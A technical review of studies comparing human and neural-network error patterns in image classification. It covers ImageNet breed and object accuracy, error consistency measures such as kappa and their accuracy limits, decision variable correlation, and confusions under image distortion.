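The first three rows cover 50 of the person's 76 errors, so about two-thirds involved limited familiarity with the classes. GoogLeNet had far less trouble with similar classes but more trouble with pictures that a person finds easy, such as one of someone wearing sunglasses.

Programs in the competition also did better on natural classes than on man-made ones. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result any program had achieved on each class and found an average accuracy of 97.0% on natural classes and 92.8% on man-made ones. Programs reached 100% on red foxes and stingrays but had trouble with hooks and water bottles. Being allowed five guesses probably helped with some animals. ImageNet has only five turtle classes, for example, so a program that recognises a turtle can guess all five.

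The person and GoogLeNet were both wrong on 30 images, whereas about five would be expected if their errors were independent, and their kappa is 0.30. Kappa between this person and a second one is 0.23, but that figure is based on 204 images and five shared errors, two of them on images with wrong labels. So observers with different weak classes can still miss many of the same images, for instance when it is unclear which of several objects the label refers to.

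### Five people who trained for two months

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020), five of the researchers took the test after much more preparation. They practised for two months on 3,000 images, including special exercises on dogs, monkeys and insects with immediate feedback. They also wrote a guide to 431 classes. During the test they could consult the guide and 100 labelled pictures of each class. They had one guess per image, and any label that applied to the picture counted as correct.

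Shankar and colleagues report accuracy for all 1,000 classes, for the classes without dogs and for the 590 object classes. Since the test had the same number of images for every class, these figures also give approximate accuracies for dogs and for other organisms:

| Observer | Dogs (118 classes) | Other organisms (292) | Objects (590) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people, average | 81% | 94% | 98% |
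| Best person overall | 86% | 98% | 99% |
| Best network | 92% | 98% | 95% |
| ResNet-50, an older network | 79% | 90% | 83% |

People scored about 17 points lower on dogs than on objects, while the best network scored about three points lower. Dogs were the weakest group for the networks too, although with 118 dog pictures, a three-point gap could be due to chance.

The images that all the people or all the networks got wrong show the same contrast. All five people were wrong on ten of the 2,000 images, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 networks were wrong on 27, and 19 of those showed objects, such as a cup and a nail. Only two images were misclassified by all the people and all the networks, and both showed dogs.

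On objects, the most accurate person scored 99.1% on the original test images and 99.8% on a new set collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. The best network fell from 95.0% to 89.1%. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes much of the usual drop on the new set to images with several valid labels. Such images can't explain the network's drop here, because Shankar and colleagues accepted any valid label.

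Three of the five people, including the one with 99.8%, had seen the test images at least six months earlier while checking labels. But the two who hadn't both scored 98.8% on the original objects, and they scored 97.0% and 98.4% on the new ones, so memory doesn't explain the lead.

Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, sorted the errors of 962 networks by probable cause. Confusion between similar classes explained up to 88% of a network's errors on organisms but at most 50% on man-made objects. With objects, networks more often named something that tends to appear in the same scene as the object. For example, one network labelled a picture of a ski mask in the mountains "ski", although the picture contained no skis. Pictures of objects are also often cluttered with things that aren't on ImageNet's list, which Peychev and colleagues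 suggest is one reason trained people still did better than networks on these pictures.

### Not seeing a difference and not knowing a name

A person can choose the wrong breed because they don't know the breeds' names or because they can't see how the breeds differ. Someone may notice that one small terrier has folded ears and another has upright ones, without knowing that the first is a Norfolk terrier and the second a Norwich terrier. Someone else may see no difference between an Eskimo dog and a Siberian husky. Labelled pictures solve the first problem almost completely, but they help with the second only if the person works out which details matter.

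The two people in the 2014 study show how much practice can help with class names. The second person had practised on only 100 images and had an error rate of 12%. Nearly half of those errors came from overlooking the right class on the list. Such errors affected about 5.9% of the second person's images and 1.2% of the first's, which accounts for about two-thirds of the difference between their error rates. Practice may not be the only reason for this difference, because they were different people.

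By 2020, the participants could search the list of classes or browse it as a tree, and they had practised for much longer. They made very few errors on objects, where the main difficulty for an untrained person is remembering that a class exists. Dogs remained hard even when participants could look at 100 pictures of each breed, so not knowing the names can't be the whole explanation. Some differences between breeds are subtle, and a photograph may not be enough to identify a mixed-breed dog.

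Reference pictures can also mislead. Someone who is shown 13 examples of the kelpie, all black, may reject a brown one, even though kelpies can be brown. That person sees the colour correctly and knows the breed's name, but doesn't know how much the breed varies. A network's thousand training examples are more likely to include some brown kelpies.

Some animals look almost identical to anyone but an expert. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes a photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper that actually shows a sidewinder, an American snake that evolved a similar appearance. The team confirmed this by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. The project's seven trained annotators were not wildlife experts, and they identified species using a website with expert-checked photographs.

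Confusion matrices give some clues about which problem an observer has. *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026) tested models that process both images and text. The models identified only 3.1% of mule deer, mainly because they confused them with a close relative. They identified 17.1% of aardvarks, which hardly resemble any other animal, and their wrong answers were scattered over unrelated species. Scattered answers suggest that the model has learned little about the animal. Errors concentrated on one lookalike could mean that the observer can't tell the two species apart, or that it can but has swapped their names.

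A better test would show people two photographs and ask whether the dogs are the same breed, without naming any breeds. Neither Dodge and Karam nor the two ImageNet teams did this, so we can't tell from their results exactly how many errors came from not knowing breed names and how many came from not seeing the differences between breeds.

### What breeds imply for small benchmarks

The same five people averaged 98% on objects and 81% on dogs. Their eyesight was the same for both, but the classes differed in how similar they were to one another and how much the people had learned about them. Low accuracy on a class can therefore reflect an observer's training as much as how the observer processes images.

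A general-purpose model can have the same kind of weakness as a person who can recognize a dog but can't name its breed. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) found that general-purpose models became less accurate with every step from broad groups of organisms to narrow ones. The best of them reached only about 68% of the accuracy of BioCLIP-2, a model trained specifically on organisms.

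People and networks have both had plenty of experience with all ten CIFAR-10 classes. If a researcher replaced those classes with ten kinds of terrier, people's weak classes could change completely even though their vision stayed the same. Networks would also do badly on a breed with very few training pictures. If people and networks have different weak classes, that is therefore poor evidence that they use different strategies, unless both know the classes about equally well. Weak classes they share may partly reflect similar gaps in training. The CIFAR-10N workers' trouble with trucks may be a small example of such a gap.

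Researchers can check whether people do badly on a class because they lack knowledge by measuring their per-class accuracy before and after practice with feedback. A weakness that disappears probably came from lack of knowledge, while one that remains after long practice more likely comes from the pictures themselves or the way people see them.

### Do networks still trail people on objects?

By 2022 the gap on ImageNet's original test images had almost closed. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) corrected some of the labels and compared newer models with the best person overall from the 2020 study. That person scored 99.0% on objects and 95.4% on organisms, and the best model, Greedy Soups, scored 98.8% and 98.4%. The 0.2-point difference on objects is a single picture out of about 590. Greedy Soups is a transformer, though, so the comparison doesn't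 show that convolutional networks had caught up.

The model and people also made different errors, despite their similar accuracy. Vasudevan and colleagues judged that more than a third of the model's remaining errors on the larger set of test images would be obvious to a person who knew the classes. Another transformer in the study labelled a picture of dough "jigsaw puzzle".

Newer studies don't report separate human and network scores for objects. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that 111 networks were within the human range over all ImageNet classes and four were above it. In 2026, Volkov and colleagues tested models on corrected labels but gave no human score. One convolutional network scored 90.5% and one transformer scored 91.4%. The largest networks have probably caught up with people on the original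 object pictures. No one seems to have repeated the comparison on the new test set, where the best person led by more than ten points in 2020.

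## Everyday objects compared image by image

People's errors on dog breeds partly reflect how much they have learned about dogs. Everyday categories such as dogs, chairs and cars avoid this problem because almost everyone knows them. Researchers can then compare errors image by image, which is a stricter test because a person and a network may both misclassify many dogs but get different pictures wrong.

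### Twenty-four objects, shown to people, monkeys and networks

Rajalingham and colleagues made 2,400 greyscale pictures of 24 objects, 100 of each. For each picture, a program drew a 3D model of the object at a random position, angle and size and placed it on a random photographic background. The background therefore gave no clue to what the object was, whereas in ordinary photographs a boat is usually on water.

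Each trial showed a picture for 100 milliseconds and then two objects, and the person clicked on the one they had just seen. The 24 objects make 276 pairs, which came up in random order. The 1,472 online workers gave about 927,000 answers. To compare individual images, the researchers focused on 240 of the pictures, ten per object, and collected about 1,400 answers for each.

Five macaque monkeys did the same task on tablets in their cages and got a drop of juice for each correct answer. They had practised on other pictures of the same 24 objects. The researchers also tested several convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to the more accurate Inception-v3. Before testing, they trained a new last layer for each network on the 24 objects.

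Rajalingham and colleagues compared the observers' sensitivity (d′) at four levels of detail:

- how well an observer tells each object from all the others
- how well it tells apart each pair of objects, which is a form of confusion matrix
- how well it recognises each picture
- how well it recognises each picture when the alternative is a particular wrong object.

For the last two levels, the researchers subtracted each object's average score, so that a picture of a camel wouldn't count as hard just because camels are hard to recognize. This left slightly more than half of the variation in people's scores for single pictures.

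### Correcting for noise

People sometimes click on the wrong object or blink at the wrong moment, so if the same group took the test twice, its scores would not correlate perfectly. A network's correlation with people would therefore fall short of 1 even if it worked exactly as they do.

To correct for this, the researchers randomly split each observer's trials into two halves and calculated the scores separately for each half. The correlation between the two halves is the observer's reliability. They then divided the correlation between the network and people by the geometric mean of the two reliabilities:

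consistency = r(network, people) / √(r(network, network) × r(people, people))

Suppose a network's scores correlate with people's at 0.56, and scores from two halves of the human data correlate at 0.81. If the network always gives the same answers, its reliability is 1, and the corrected score is 0.56 / √0.81, or about 0.62. The researchers repeated this calculation with ten random splits.

As a human baseline, five further people did about 53,000 trials each, and the researchers pooled their answers. These are the corrected scores against the main group of people:

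| Level of comparison | Raw pixels | Networks | Monkeys | Five other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each object | 0.40 | close to monkeys | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Each pair of objects | 0.41 | above 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Each picture | – | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| Each picture with each wrong object | – | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

(The 0.62 and 0.53 are for Inception-v3, which agreed with people best. "Raw pixels" is a program that classifies pictures directly from their brightness values.)

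On pairs of objects, the networks agreed with people at least as well as monkeys did. People, monkeys and networks all often confused camels with dogs, for example. On single images, the monkeys agreed with people more closely than the networks did. Inception-v3 accounted for 38% of the predictable variation, the monkeys for 59% and other people for 92%, as measured by the square of the corrected score.

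On pairs of objects, the raw-pixel program scored only about half as high as the networks. So these confusions, unlike the clusters of confused traffic signs, don't appear in every program that can separate the classes. This makes them better evidence that networks and people have something in common, but the pictures of an object that were hard for the networks still differed from those that were hard for people.

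A later study, *Marmoset core visual object recognition behavior is comparable to that of macaques* (2022), found that marmosets agree with people about as closely as macaques do. Scores for single images correlated at 0.73 between marmosets and people and at 0.77 between macaques and people. Close agreement with people on single images therefore requires neither a human brain nor a large one.

### Attempts to close the gap

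The networks might have done badly for some incidental reason, so Rajalingham and colleagues tried several changes to Inception-v3. They made its input sharp in the centre and coarse at the edges, as in the human retina. They changed the type of classifier in the last layer and trained it on more examples. They also trained the network further on about 6.9 million artificial pictures of other objects, made in the same way as the test pictures. None of these changes significantly improved its agreement with people on single images. Training only on artificial pictures made agreement worse.

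Another possibility is that each network resembles some individual person but not the average. The researchers had too few answers from each person to test this directly, so they pooled the answers of several separately trained copies of Inception-v3. The pool agreed with people better than a single copy did, but they projected that even a pool of infinitely many copies would agree with people less than the monkeys did.

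The networks also differed from people in similar ways. For each network, the researchers removed the part of its image scores that people's scores could predict, then compared what was left across networks. Networks with different architectures shared about 70% of this remaining variation, and copies of one architecture shared 79%. When the researchers kept the architecture but changed the training pictures, the figure fell to 57%. Much of the similarity between networks may therefore come from training on the same photographs.

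### Sixteen networks and four kinds of picture

Geirhos and colleagues used error consistency (kappa) to compare individual people with individual networks. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The sixteen networks, all trained on ImageNet, ranged from AlexNet to the 152-layer ResNet-152. The comparison used four kinds of picture:

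- 1,280 pictures in which a program had given one object the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant
- 160 outlines, which look like line drawings
- 160 silhouettes, filled in with black
- ordinary photographs from ImageNet.

Ten people judged each of the first three sets, and two people judged the photographs. The researchers chose unusual pictures partly because people and networks both get about 96% of ordinary photographs right, which leaves few errors to compare.

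On the pictures with conflicting shape and texture, the average kappa between two people was 0.331, slightly above the 0.27 between two of Ho-Phuoc's students. It was only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and 0.080 between people and AlexNet, which is older and much less accurate on photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues also tested CORnet-S, a network whose design imitates the brain. It has recurrent connections, which feed a layer's output back into the same layer, and it was then the leading behavioural and neural model on a benchmark called Brain-Score. Its kappa with people was 0.066, no better than ResNet-50's, but its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.711.

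These values are easier to interpret as accuracies. On these pictures, the right answer is the category of the shape. By that standard, people averaged 78% and both ResNet-50 and CORnet-S scored 18%. Combining the accuracies with kappa gives the following estimates, which treat all ten people as equally accurate:

| Observer | Compared with | Accuracy where the other was right | Accuracy where the other was wrong | Difference |
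|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Another person | 85% | 52% | 33 points |
| Person | ResNet-50 | 90% | 75% | 16 points |
| CORnet-S | ResNet-50 | 76% | 5% | 71 points |

Another person's mistake on a picture is a strong sign that the picture is hard. A mistake by ResNet-50 is a much weaker sign, because the network was wrong on 82% of the pictures.

For the conflicting pictures and the outlines, kappa between people and networks was near zero on average, and it was no higher for networks that were more accurate on ImageNet. For silhouettes, however, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy had higher kappas with people, and ImageNet accuracy explained about 25% of the variation. On ordinary photographs, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy had lower kappas with people, but this result is based on two people and very few errors.

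Geirhos and colleagues conclude that people and these networks very likely use different strategies, though the gap narrows on silhouettes. They also report that networks trained to rely more on shape agreed more with people. Kappa was 0.068 for a network that followed shape in 21% of its decisions and 0.195 for one that did so in 81%. The second network would also have been right more often on these pictures, which alone can raise kappa.

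### Where people look and which images they get wrong

van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared 45 people with three convolutional networks on 420 photographs from 12 classes. People saw a photograph for 150 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and chose a class. Each person classified half of the photographs, so about 22 people judged each one.

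Two of the networks, a standard 18-layer ResNet18 and vNet, learned from the same 15,000 or so photographs. The units in vNet respond to gradually larger parts of the image from layer to layer, as cells in the human visual system do. The third network was a ResNet18 that had first trained on ImageNet. People averaged 90%, while the first ResNet18 scored 70%, vNet 76% and the ImageNet-trained ResNet18 95%.

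People and both of the less accurate networks did better on objects such as trains and beds than on people and animals. People's confusions were mostly between similar classes, such as dogs and cats or fish and snakes. But the photographs that people got wrong were hardly the ones that the networks got wrong:

| Pair | Correlation of accuracy across photographs |
|---|---|
| People and ResNet18 | 0.03 |
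| People and ResNet18 with ImageNet training | 0.07 |
| People and vNet | 0.13 |
| ResNet18 with and without ImageNet training | 0.24 |
| vNet and ResNet18 with ImageNet training | 0.20 |
| vNet and ResNet18 | 0.55 |

The correlation of 0.55 is between two networks with different designs but the same training photographs. The correlation between the two versions of ResNet18, which share a design but had different training, is less than half as high. This again suggests that training photographs matter more than architecture, although the ImageNet-trained version's much higher accuracy also limits its correlation with the others.

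The low correlations with people are harder to interpret, because the study doesn't report how well one half of the participants predicted the other half. Human accuracy was also close to the maximum. For at least 205 of the 420 photographs, everyone who judged the photograph got it right, so the human scores don't vary across those photographs. The photographs also appeared to one side of where people were looking, so some human errors may come from blurry peripheral vision, which the networks don't have.

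The researchers also tracked people's eyes. They divided each photograph into 16 blocks and compared the block people looked at first with the block that contributed most to each network's answer. The two blocks matched on 17% of photographs for vNet and 12% for the ResNet18 with the same training, compared with 6% for a random choice. The ImageNet-trained network matched people least often, although it was more accurate than they were. People tend to look at the centre of a picture whatever it shows, and vNet also favoured the central blocks, so some of its advantage could come from that shared preference rather than from using the same features.

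### How different accuracies limit kappa

A serious objection to Geirhos and colleagues' low kappa values is that kappa can't be high when two observers' accuracies are far apart. If one observer is right much more often than the other, it must be right on many images that the other gets wrong.

Consider the average accuracies that the paper's text gives for silhouettes, 75% for people and 54% for networks. Agreement is highest if people are right on every silhouette that the network gets right. The two still differ on the remaining 21% of silhouettes, so observed agreement is at most 0.79. Expected agreement is 0.75 × 0.54 + 0.25 × 0.46 = 0.52, and the highest possible kappa is

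(0.79 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.56

The true limit is probably lower. The 54% is ResNet-50's accuracy, and the individual scores in the paper's appendix give an average of only 45% for the sixteen networks. The same appendix makes it possible to calculate the limits for all three kinds of unusual picture:

| Kind of picture | People's accuracy | Networks' accuracy | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
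| Conflicting shape and texture | 78% | 18% | 0.12 |
| Outlines | 87% | 23% | 0.08 |
| Silhouettes | 75% | 45% | 0.42 |

ResNet-50's kappa of 0.068 on the conflicting pictures is therefore more than half the maximum. Even if people had been right on every picture that ResNet-50 got right, the difference in accuracy in the earlier table would have been only 27 points, compared with 33 between two people, so no network with 18% accuracy could have matched the human baseline. On outlines, a kappa close to zero was almost guaranteed.

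This may also explain part of the exception for silhouettes. Kappa could rise further there, and its upper limit grew with the network's accuracy, from about 0.19 for the weakest network, which got 24% of the silhouettes right, to 0.59 for the strongest, which got 56% right. Kappa could therefore rise with ImageNet accuracy even if the better networks' errors were no more like people's.

Geirhos and colleagues derived these limits in their paper and wrote that kappa "corrects for accuracy but is not independent from it". But they didn't use the limits to adjust their comparison of people and networks.

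The low accuracy is still informative. People mostly name the shape in pictures whose shape and texture conflict, while ResNet-50 mostly classifies them by texture. These answers are good evidence of different strategies on these pictures, and the low kappa adds little to that evidence.

The scores in Rajalingham and colleagues' study don't have this limit, because a correlation stays the same if one observer is worse on every picture by the same amount. Their finding is therefore stronger evidence that different pictures are hard for networks and for people, even though the pictures were artificial.

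### Decision variable correlation

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, argue that the difference in accuracy accounts for at least part of the low agreement between people and networks. They derive a limit that depends only on the difference in accuracy, d:

highest possible kappa = (1 − d)² / (1 + d²)

When two accuracies differ by 21 percentage points (d = 0.21), kappa can be at most 0.60. For accuracies of 75% and 54%, the limit is 0.56. In a reanalysis of the answers to the outlines, kappa was low wherever the accuracies were far apart.

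Qian and colleagues also question the high agreement between networks. Geirhos and colleagues averaged each network's probabilities within each broad category, a method they describe as optimal. Qian and colleagues found that on outlines this averaging made the networks choose a few categories far too often. When they instead trained a new classifier on each network's internal values, accuracy rose, and the networks favored certain categories less and agreed less with one another.

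An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two networks only answer with the same four of the 16 categories. Each gets 80% of the pictures in those four categories right, and their errors within them are independent. Each network then scores 20% overall. Both are right on 16% of all pictures and both are wrong on 76%, so observed agreement is 0.92. Expected agreement is 0.68, which gives a kappa of 0.75. This is higher than the 0.711 between CORnet-S and ResNet-50, even though the invented networks share only their preference for four answers.

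Qian and colleagues' alternative measure compares how strongly each observer favours an answer. For each pair of classes, such as cars and chairs, they find the direction in an observer's internal values that best separates the two. An image's position along that direction is its decision variable. An image far towards the "car" end is clearly a car to that observer, and one near the middle is ambiguous. They correlate these positions between two observers across the images of a class. A general preference for "car" doesn't change the correlation, because it shifts the cutoff between the two answers without moving the images.

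The measure requires access to internal values, so the researchers used recordings of about 100 brain cells from each of two macaques that had looked at 3,200 pictures. They compared these recordings with 43 networks trained on ImageNet, most of them convolutional, and corrected for noise by splitting each set of cells or network units in half.

| Pair | Decision variable correlation | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
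| Two monkeys | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Monkey and network | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Two networks | similar to two monkeys | 0.23 |

(For kappa, a trained classifier turned the internal values into answers.)

With these methods, networks no longer agree with one another much more than two animals do. Agreement between a monkey and a network is about half the agreement between two monkeys, a much smaller gap than the one between 0.331 and 0.068. Differences in accuracy and preferences for certain answers can't explain the whole gap, because part of it remains.

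Qian and colleagues also found that more accurate networks agreed less with the monkeys (a correlation of −0.70 between ImageNet accuracy and agreement). But in the study by Rajalingham and colleagues, networks that performed better agreed more on single images (a correlation of 0.97). The most accurate network in that study was Inception-v3, which gets about 77% of ImageNet photographs right, while Qian and colleagues included networks that get up to 85% right. Agreement may have improved up to a point and then declined, though the two studies also used different measures.

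Qian and colleagues' main results come from only two monkeys, which viewed pictures without having to classify them. The researchers warn against applying the results directly to people.

### How precise the values are

No one seems to have published a direct reply to Qian and colleagues. The closest is the 2025 work by Klein and colleagues on the uncertainty of kappa. Klein's group includes two of the three researchers behind the 2020 study. They agree that kappa can't be high between observers with very different accuracies, and that this alone would make two people appear more consistent than a person and a network.

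They extend their idea of copied outcomes to a person and a network with different accuracies:

kappa = copied share × 2a(1 − a) / (1 − expected agreement)

where a is the person's accuracy. On the conflicting pictures, ResNet-50 would have to copy about 13% of a person's outcomes to reach a kappa of 0.068. A second person of equal accuracy would have to copy 33% to reach 0.331. By this measure, people agree with one another about two and a half times as much as they agree with the network, compared with almost five times when measured by kappa.

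If people are right on exactly half of the images, kappa equals the copied share regardless of the network's accuracy. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend that studies comparing people with several networks use a task hard enough that people score about 50%. Their general advice is to aim for around 75%, which also takes into account that people lose motivation when a task is too hard.

Klein and colleagues also calculated how much kappa varies with the choice of images. With 400 images and a true kappa of 0.5, the 95% interval is about 0.2 wide. Geirhos and colleagues had only 160 outlines and 160 silhouettes, so their kappa between one person and one network is even less certain. Averaging over ten people helps, but it can't remove the uncertainty from the choice of images, because all ten saw the same ones.

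In a reanalysis of a larger 2021 dataset, where people and 52 models had classified distorted pictures, people still agreed with one another more than with the models. The ranking of the models was much less certain, because every model's interval overlapped with its neighbours'. On Brain-Score, one model came first, but any of the top ten could have been second. Differences as small as the one between ResNet-50 (0.068) and AlexNet (0.080) are therefore weak evidence of which network is more like a person.

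### LAION-C: people at 47%

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested people and 58 models on photographs with six kinds of artificial distortion, such as pasted-on stickers, each at five strengths. Nineteen people each saw 600 pictures, for 2.5 seconds apiece, and chose one of 16 categories for each. They averaged 47% correct, and the best person scored 55%. The best model, a transformer, scored 68%. The largest ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, scored 55%, the same as the best person, while ResNet-50 scored 20%.

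Because people's accuracy is so close to 50%, kappa is almost the same as the copied share, and the best models are accurate enough for a fairly high kappa to be possible. Kappa between people and models ranges from 0.15 to 0.45 in one of the paper's charts, but the main text gives a range of 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more like people.

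That conclusion lacks a human baseline, because only one person saw each picture and kappa between two people can't be calculated. If two people reached a kappa of 0.33 on these pictures, as they did on those with conflicting shape and texture, the models at the top of the range would already agree with people as well as people agree with one another.

The values could also be too high. Li and colleagues describe comparing each model with a single list of all the human answers, which seems to combine the five strengths of distortion. People and models both make more errors when the distortion is stronger, so combining the strengths produces agreement by itself. Suppose a person and a model both get 95%, 70%, 45%, 25% and 10% right at the five strengths, and their errors at each strength are independent. Kappa over all the pictures would still be about 0.37.

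Accuracy on the pictures with stickers is better evidence of a difference in strategy. The stickers cover between 66% and 92% of the object, depending on the strength. The best model got 53% of these pictures right, compared with 36% for the best person. Li and colleagues suspect that models recognise some of them from the background that remains visible.

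## Confusions when images are degraded

People and modern networks make few mistakes on clear photographs, so researchers blur images, add noise or lower the contrast to make errors frequent enough to compare. Each distortion also removes some kinds of information and leaves others. Blur, for example, destroys fine texture but preserves the overall layout, so it should cause more errors for an observer that relies on texture.

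People have an advantage with degraded images because they have spent their lives looking through rain, fog and dirty windows, while most networks have trained only on clear photographs. Researchers can reduce this advantage by training networks on distorted images too.

### Eight classes at 100 milliseconds

In *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, Dodge and Karam (2017) used an easier task than their dog-breed test but allowed much less time. Eight people sorted photographs into eight classes, including butterflies, elephants and flamingos. Each picture stayed on the screen for 100 milliseconds, too short for an eye movement. Each person classified 40 clean pictures, and their average accuracy was 99.3%, or about two errors in 320 answers, which is too few to show which classes people confuse.

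Dodge and Karam then blurred 80 other pictures and added random noise to another 80, at five strengths each. As in the dog-breed test, people saw the strongest distortion first and a milder one only after a wrong answer. The researchers gave three convolutional networks the same test. They had adapted each network to the eight classes twice, once with only clean pictures and once with a mixture in which half were distorted.

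People were far more accurate on the distorted pictures than networks trained on clean ones. Networks trained on distorted pictures came close to people at most levels of distortion but fell behind at the highest.

Under heavy distortion, a network trained on clean pictures tended to give every picture the same label, much as in Dodge and Karam's dog-breed test. After training on distorted pictures, its confusion matrix was closer to the human one. But Dodge and Karam compared the matrices by subtracting one from the other, including the correct answers on the diagonal. The network had also become much more accurate, which would bring the matrices closer even if its remaining errors did not resemble people's.

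The test also favours observers who vary their guesses, because a correct answer at one strength counts as correct at all milder ones. Someone who guesses at random among eight classes is right 12.5% of the time at the strongest setting, but is credited with 23% at the next and 33% at the one after. A network that always answers "llama" stays at 12.5%. This may exaggerate people's lead at intermediate strengths, though not at the strongest.

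### Matching accuracy instead of noise

Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017), in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, had five people and three convolutional networks sort noisy photographs into 16 everyday categories. To control for accuracy, they compared the confusion matrices at noise levels where people and networks were about equally accurate. The table gives these noise levels as the largest amount by which the noise could change a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

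| Accuracy | People | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 45.6% | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 16.8% | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

(AlexNet got only 70% right even without noise, so its match in the top row is loose.)

At the highest accuracy, most cells of the human and network confusion matrices did not differ significantly. At the two lower accuracies they differed substantially, because the networks increasingly assigned pictures to a few categories. At a noise level of 0.35, AlexNet classified 92% of all pictures as "bottle" and GoogLeNet 86%, while VGG-16 classified 62.5% as "dog". People still used all 16 categories about equally.

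The similarity at high accuracy is less certain than the difference at low accuracy, because the test could miss quite large differences. The five people together saw only 50 pictures per category at each noise level, and the researchers set a very strict significance threshold because they were testing 2,448 cells. If a network labelled 2% of cats as dogs, people would have had to label at least 16% of them as dogs for the difference to pass. The differences at lower accuracy did pass, and unequal accuracy can't explain them.

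### Twelve distortions

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, extended the experiment to twelve kinds of distortion and 82,880 human answers. Some distortions changed only the colours, while others blurred, rotated or warped the picture, lowered its contrast or added noise. Three to six people took part in each experiment. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask, and had 1.5 seconds to choose one of the 16 categories.

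People and three standard networks trained on ImageNet were about equally accurate when only the colours changed. People did slightly better with low contrast and much better with noise, blur, rotation and warping.

The researchers measured how evenly an observer used the 16 answers with entropy:

H = −Σ p(answer) × log₂ p(answer)

Here p is the share of pictures that received a given answer. Entropy is 4 bits when an observer uses all 16 answers equally often and 0 when the answer is always the same. AlexNet's 92% for "bottle" in the 2017 experiment means its entropy was at most 0.7 bits. As distortions became stronger, people kept spreading their answers fairly evenly, while the networks' entropy fell.

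The favoured answer also changed with the distortion. ResNet-152 answered almost only "bottle" under strong noise, but preferred "dog" or "bird" under phase noise, which misaligns the wave patterns that make up a picture. The frequency of each category in the training photographs didn't fully explain these preferences. In 2017, Geirhos and colleagues suggested that a network may treat noise as part of an object's surface, while people see it as a layer in front of the object. Neither study tested this.

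At the strongest distortions, this difference is weak evidence about vision. When a picture contains no usable information, always answering "bottle" is right one time in 16, as often as random guessing. The researchers had told people to guess when unsure, and people naturally vary their guesses. The matched comparison at 45.6% accuracy is better evidence, because both people and networks could still recognise many of the pictures.

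### Training on one distortion at a time

Geirhos and colleagues also trained copies of a 50-layer residual network from scratch, each on images with a different distortion. The table compares these networks' accuracy with that of people and of a copy trained only on ordinary colour photographs.

| Distortion in the test | People | Network trained on ordinary photographs | Network trained on this distortion |
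|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 45.6% | 6.2% | 80.3% |
| Blur | 49.8% | 21.1% | 92.6% |
| Low contrast | 47.6% | 13.1% | 89.4% |
| Phase noise | 57.4% | 23.3% | 81.4% |
| Rotation by 90° | 78.5% | 36.5% | 89.0% |

Each network easily beat people on the distortion it was trained on. But no network trained on a single distortion beat people on a different one, apart from changes between colour and greyscale. The network trained on uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount, got only 8.1% of clean colour photographs right. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, scored 79.4% on that noise and 10.2% on uniform noise.

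Training on more kinds of distortion didn't solve the problem. A network trained on every distortion in this part of the study except uniform noise scored only 11% on uniform noise. One partial exception was a network trained on both uniform noise and blur, which scored 79% on low-contrast pictures, well above people's 48%, but its noisy training pictures already had reduced contrast.

People had only about ten minutes of practice before each experiment, and many of the distortions don't occur in everyday life. The researchers didn't test people on salt-and-pepper noise, but expected them to do about as well as on uniform noise. These results suggest that the networks learned to handle one kind of noise, while people can ignore many kinds. A network that beats people on noisy pictures may therefore still recognise the pictures very differently.

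### The direction of confusions

A confusion matrix records cats mistaken for dogs separately from dogs mistaken for cats. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, reanalysed the 2018 data to see whether mistakes between two classes were more common in one direction. Psychologists have long known that people's judgements of similarity can be asymmetric. For example, people find an ellipse more like a circle than a circle is like an ellipse.

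Caglar and colleagues use two measures. Breadth is the share of class pairs in which the two error rates differ at all. Strength is the average size of the difference among those pairs. Suppose a person and a network each see 100 cats, 100 dogs and 100 bears, and each makes 30 errors:

| Mistake | Person | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat called dog | 9 | 30 |
| Dog called cat | 4 | 0 |
| Cat called bear | 5 | 0 |
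| Bear called cat | 2 | 0 |
| Dog called bear | 7 | 0 |
| Bear called dog | 3 | 0 |

The person and the network are both 90% accurate. The person's error rates differ in all three pairs, by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.04, so breadth is 1 and strength is 0.04. The network's error rates differ in only one pair, by 0.30, so breadth is 0.33 and strength is 0.30.

The real experiments have 16 categories and therefore 120 pairs. Caglar and colleagues calculated both measures for each distortion level and averaged the results:

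| Observers | Breadth | Strength | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.712 | 0.042 | 56% |
| All networks | 0.535 | 0.141 | 51% |
| Three standard networks | about 0.45 | 0.12 to 0.15 | 50 to 52% |
| Specialised networks | 0.503 | 0.030 | 79% |
| Networks trained on many distortions | 0.583 | 0.025 | 78% |

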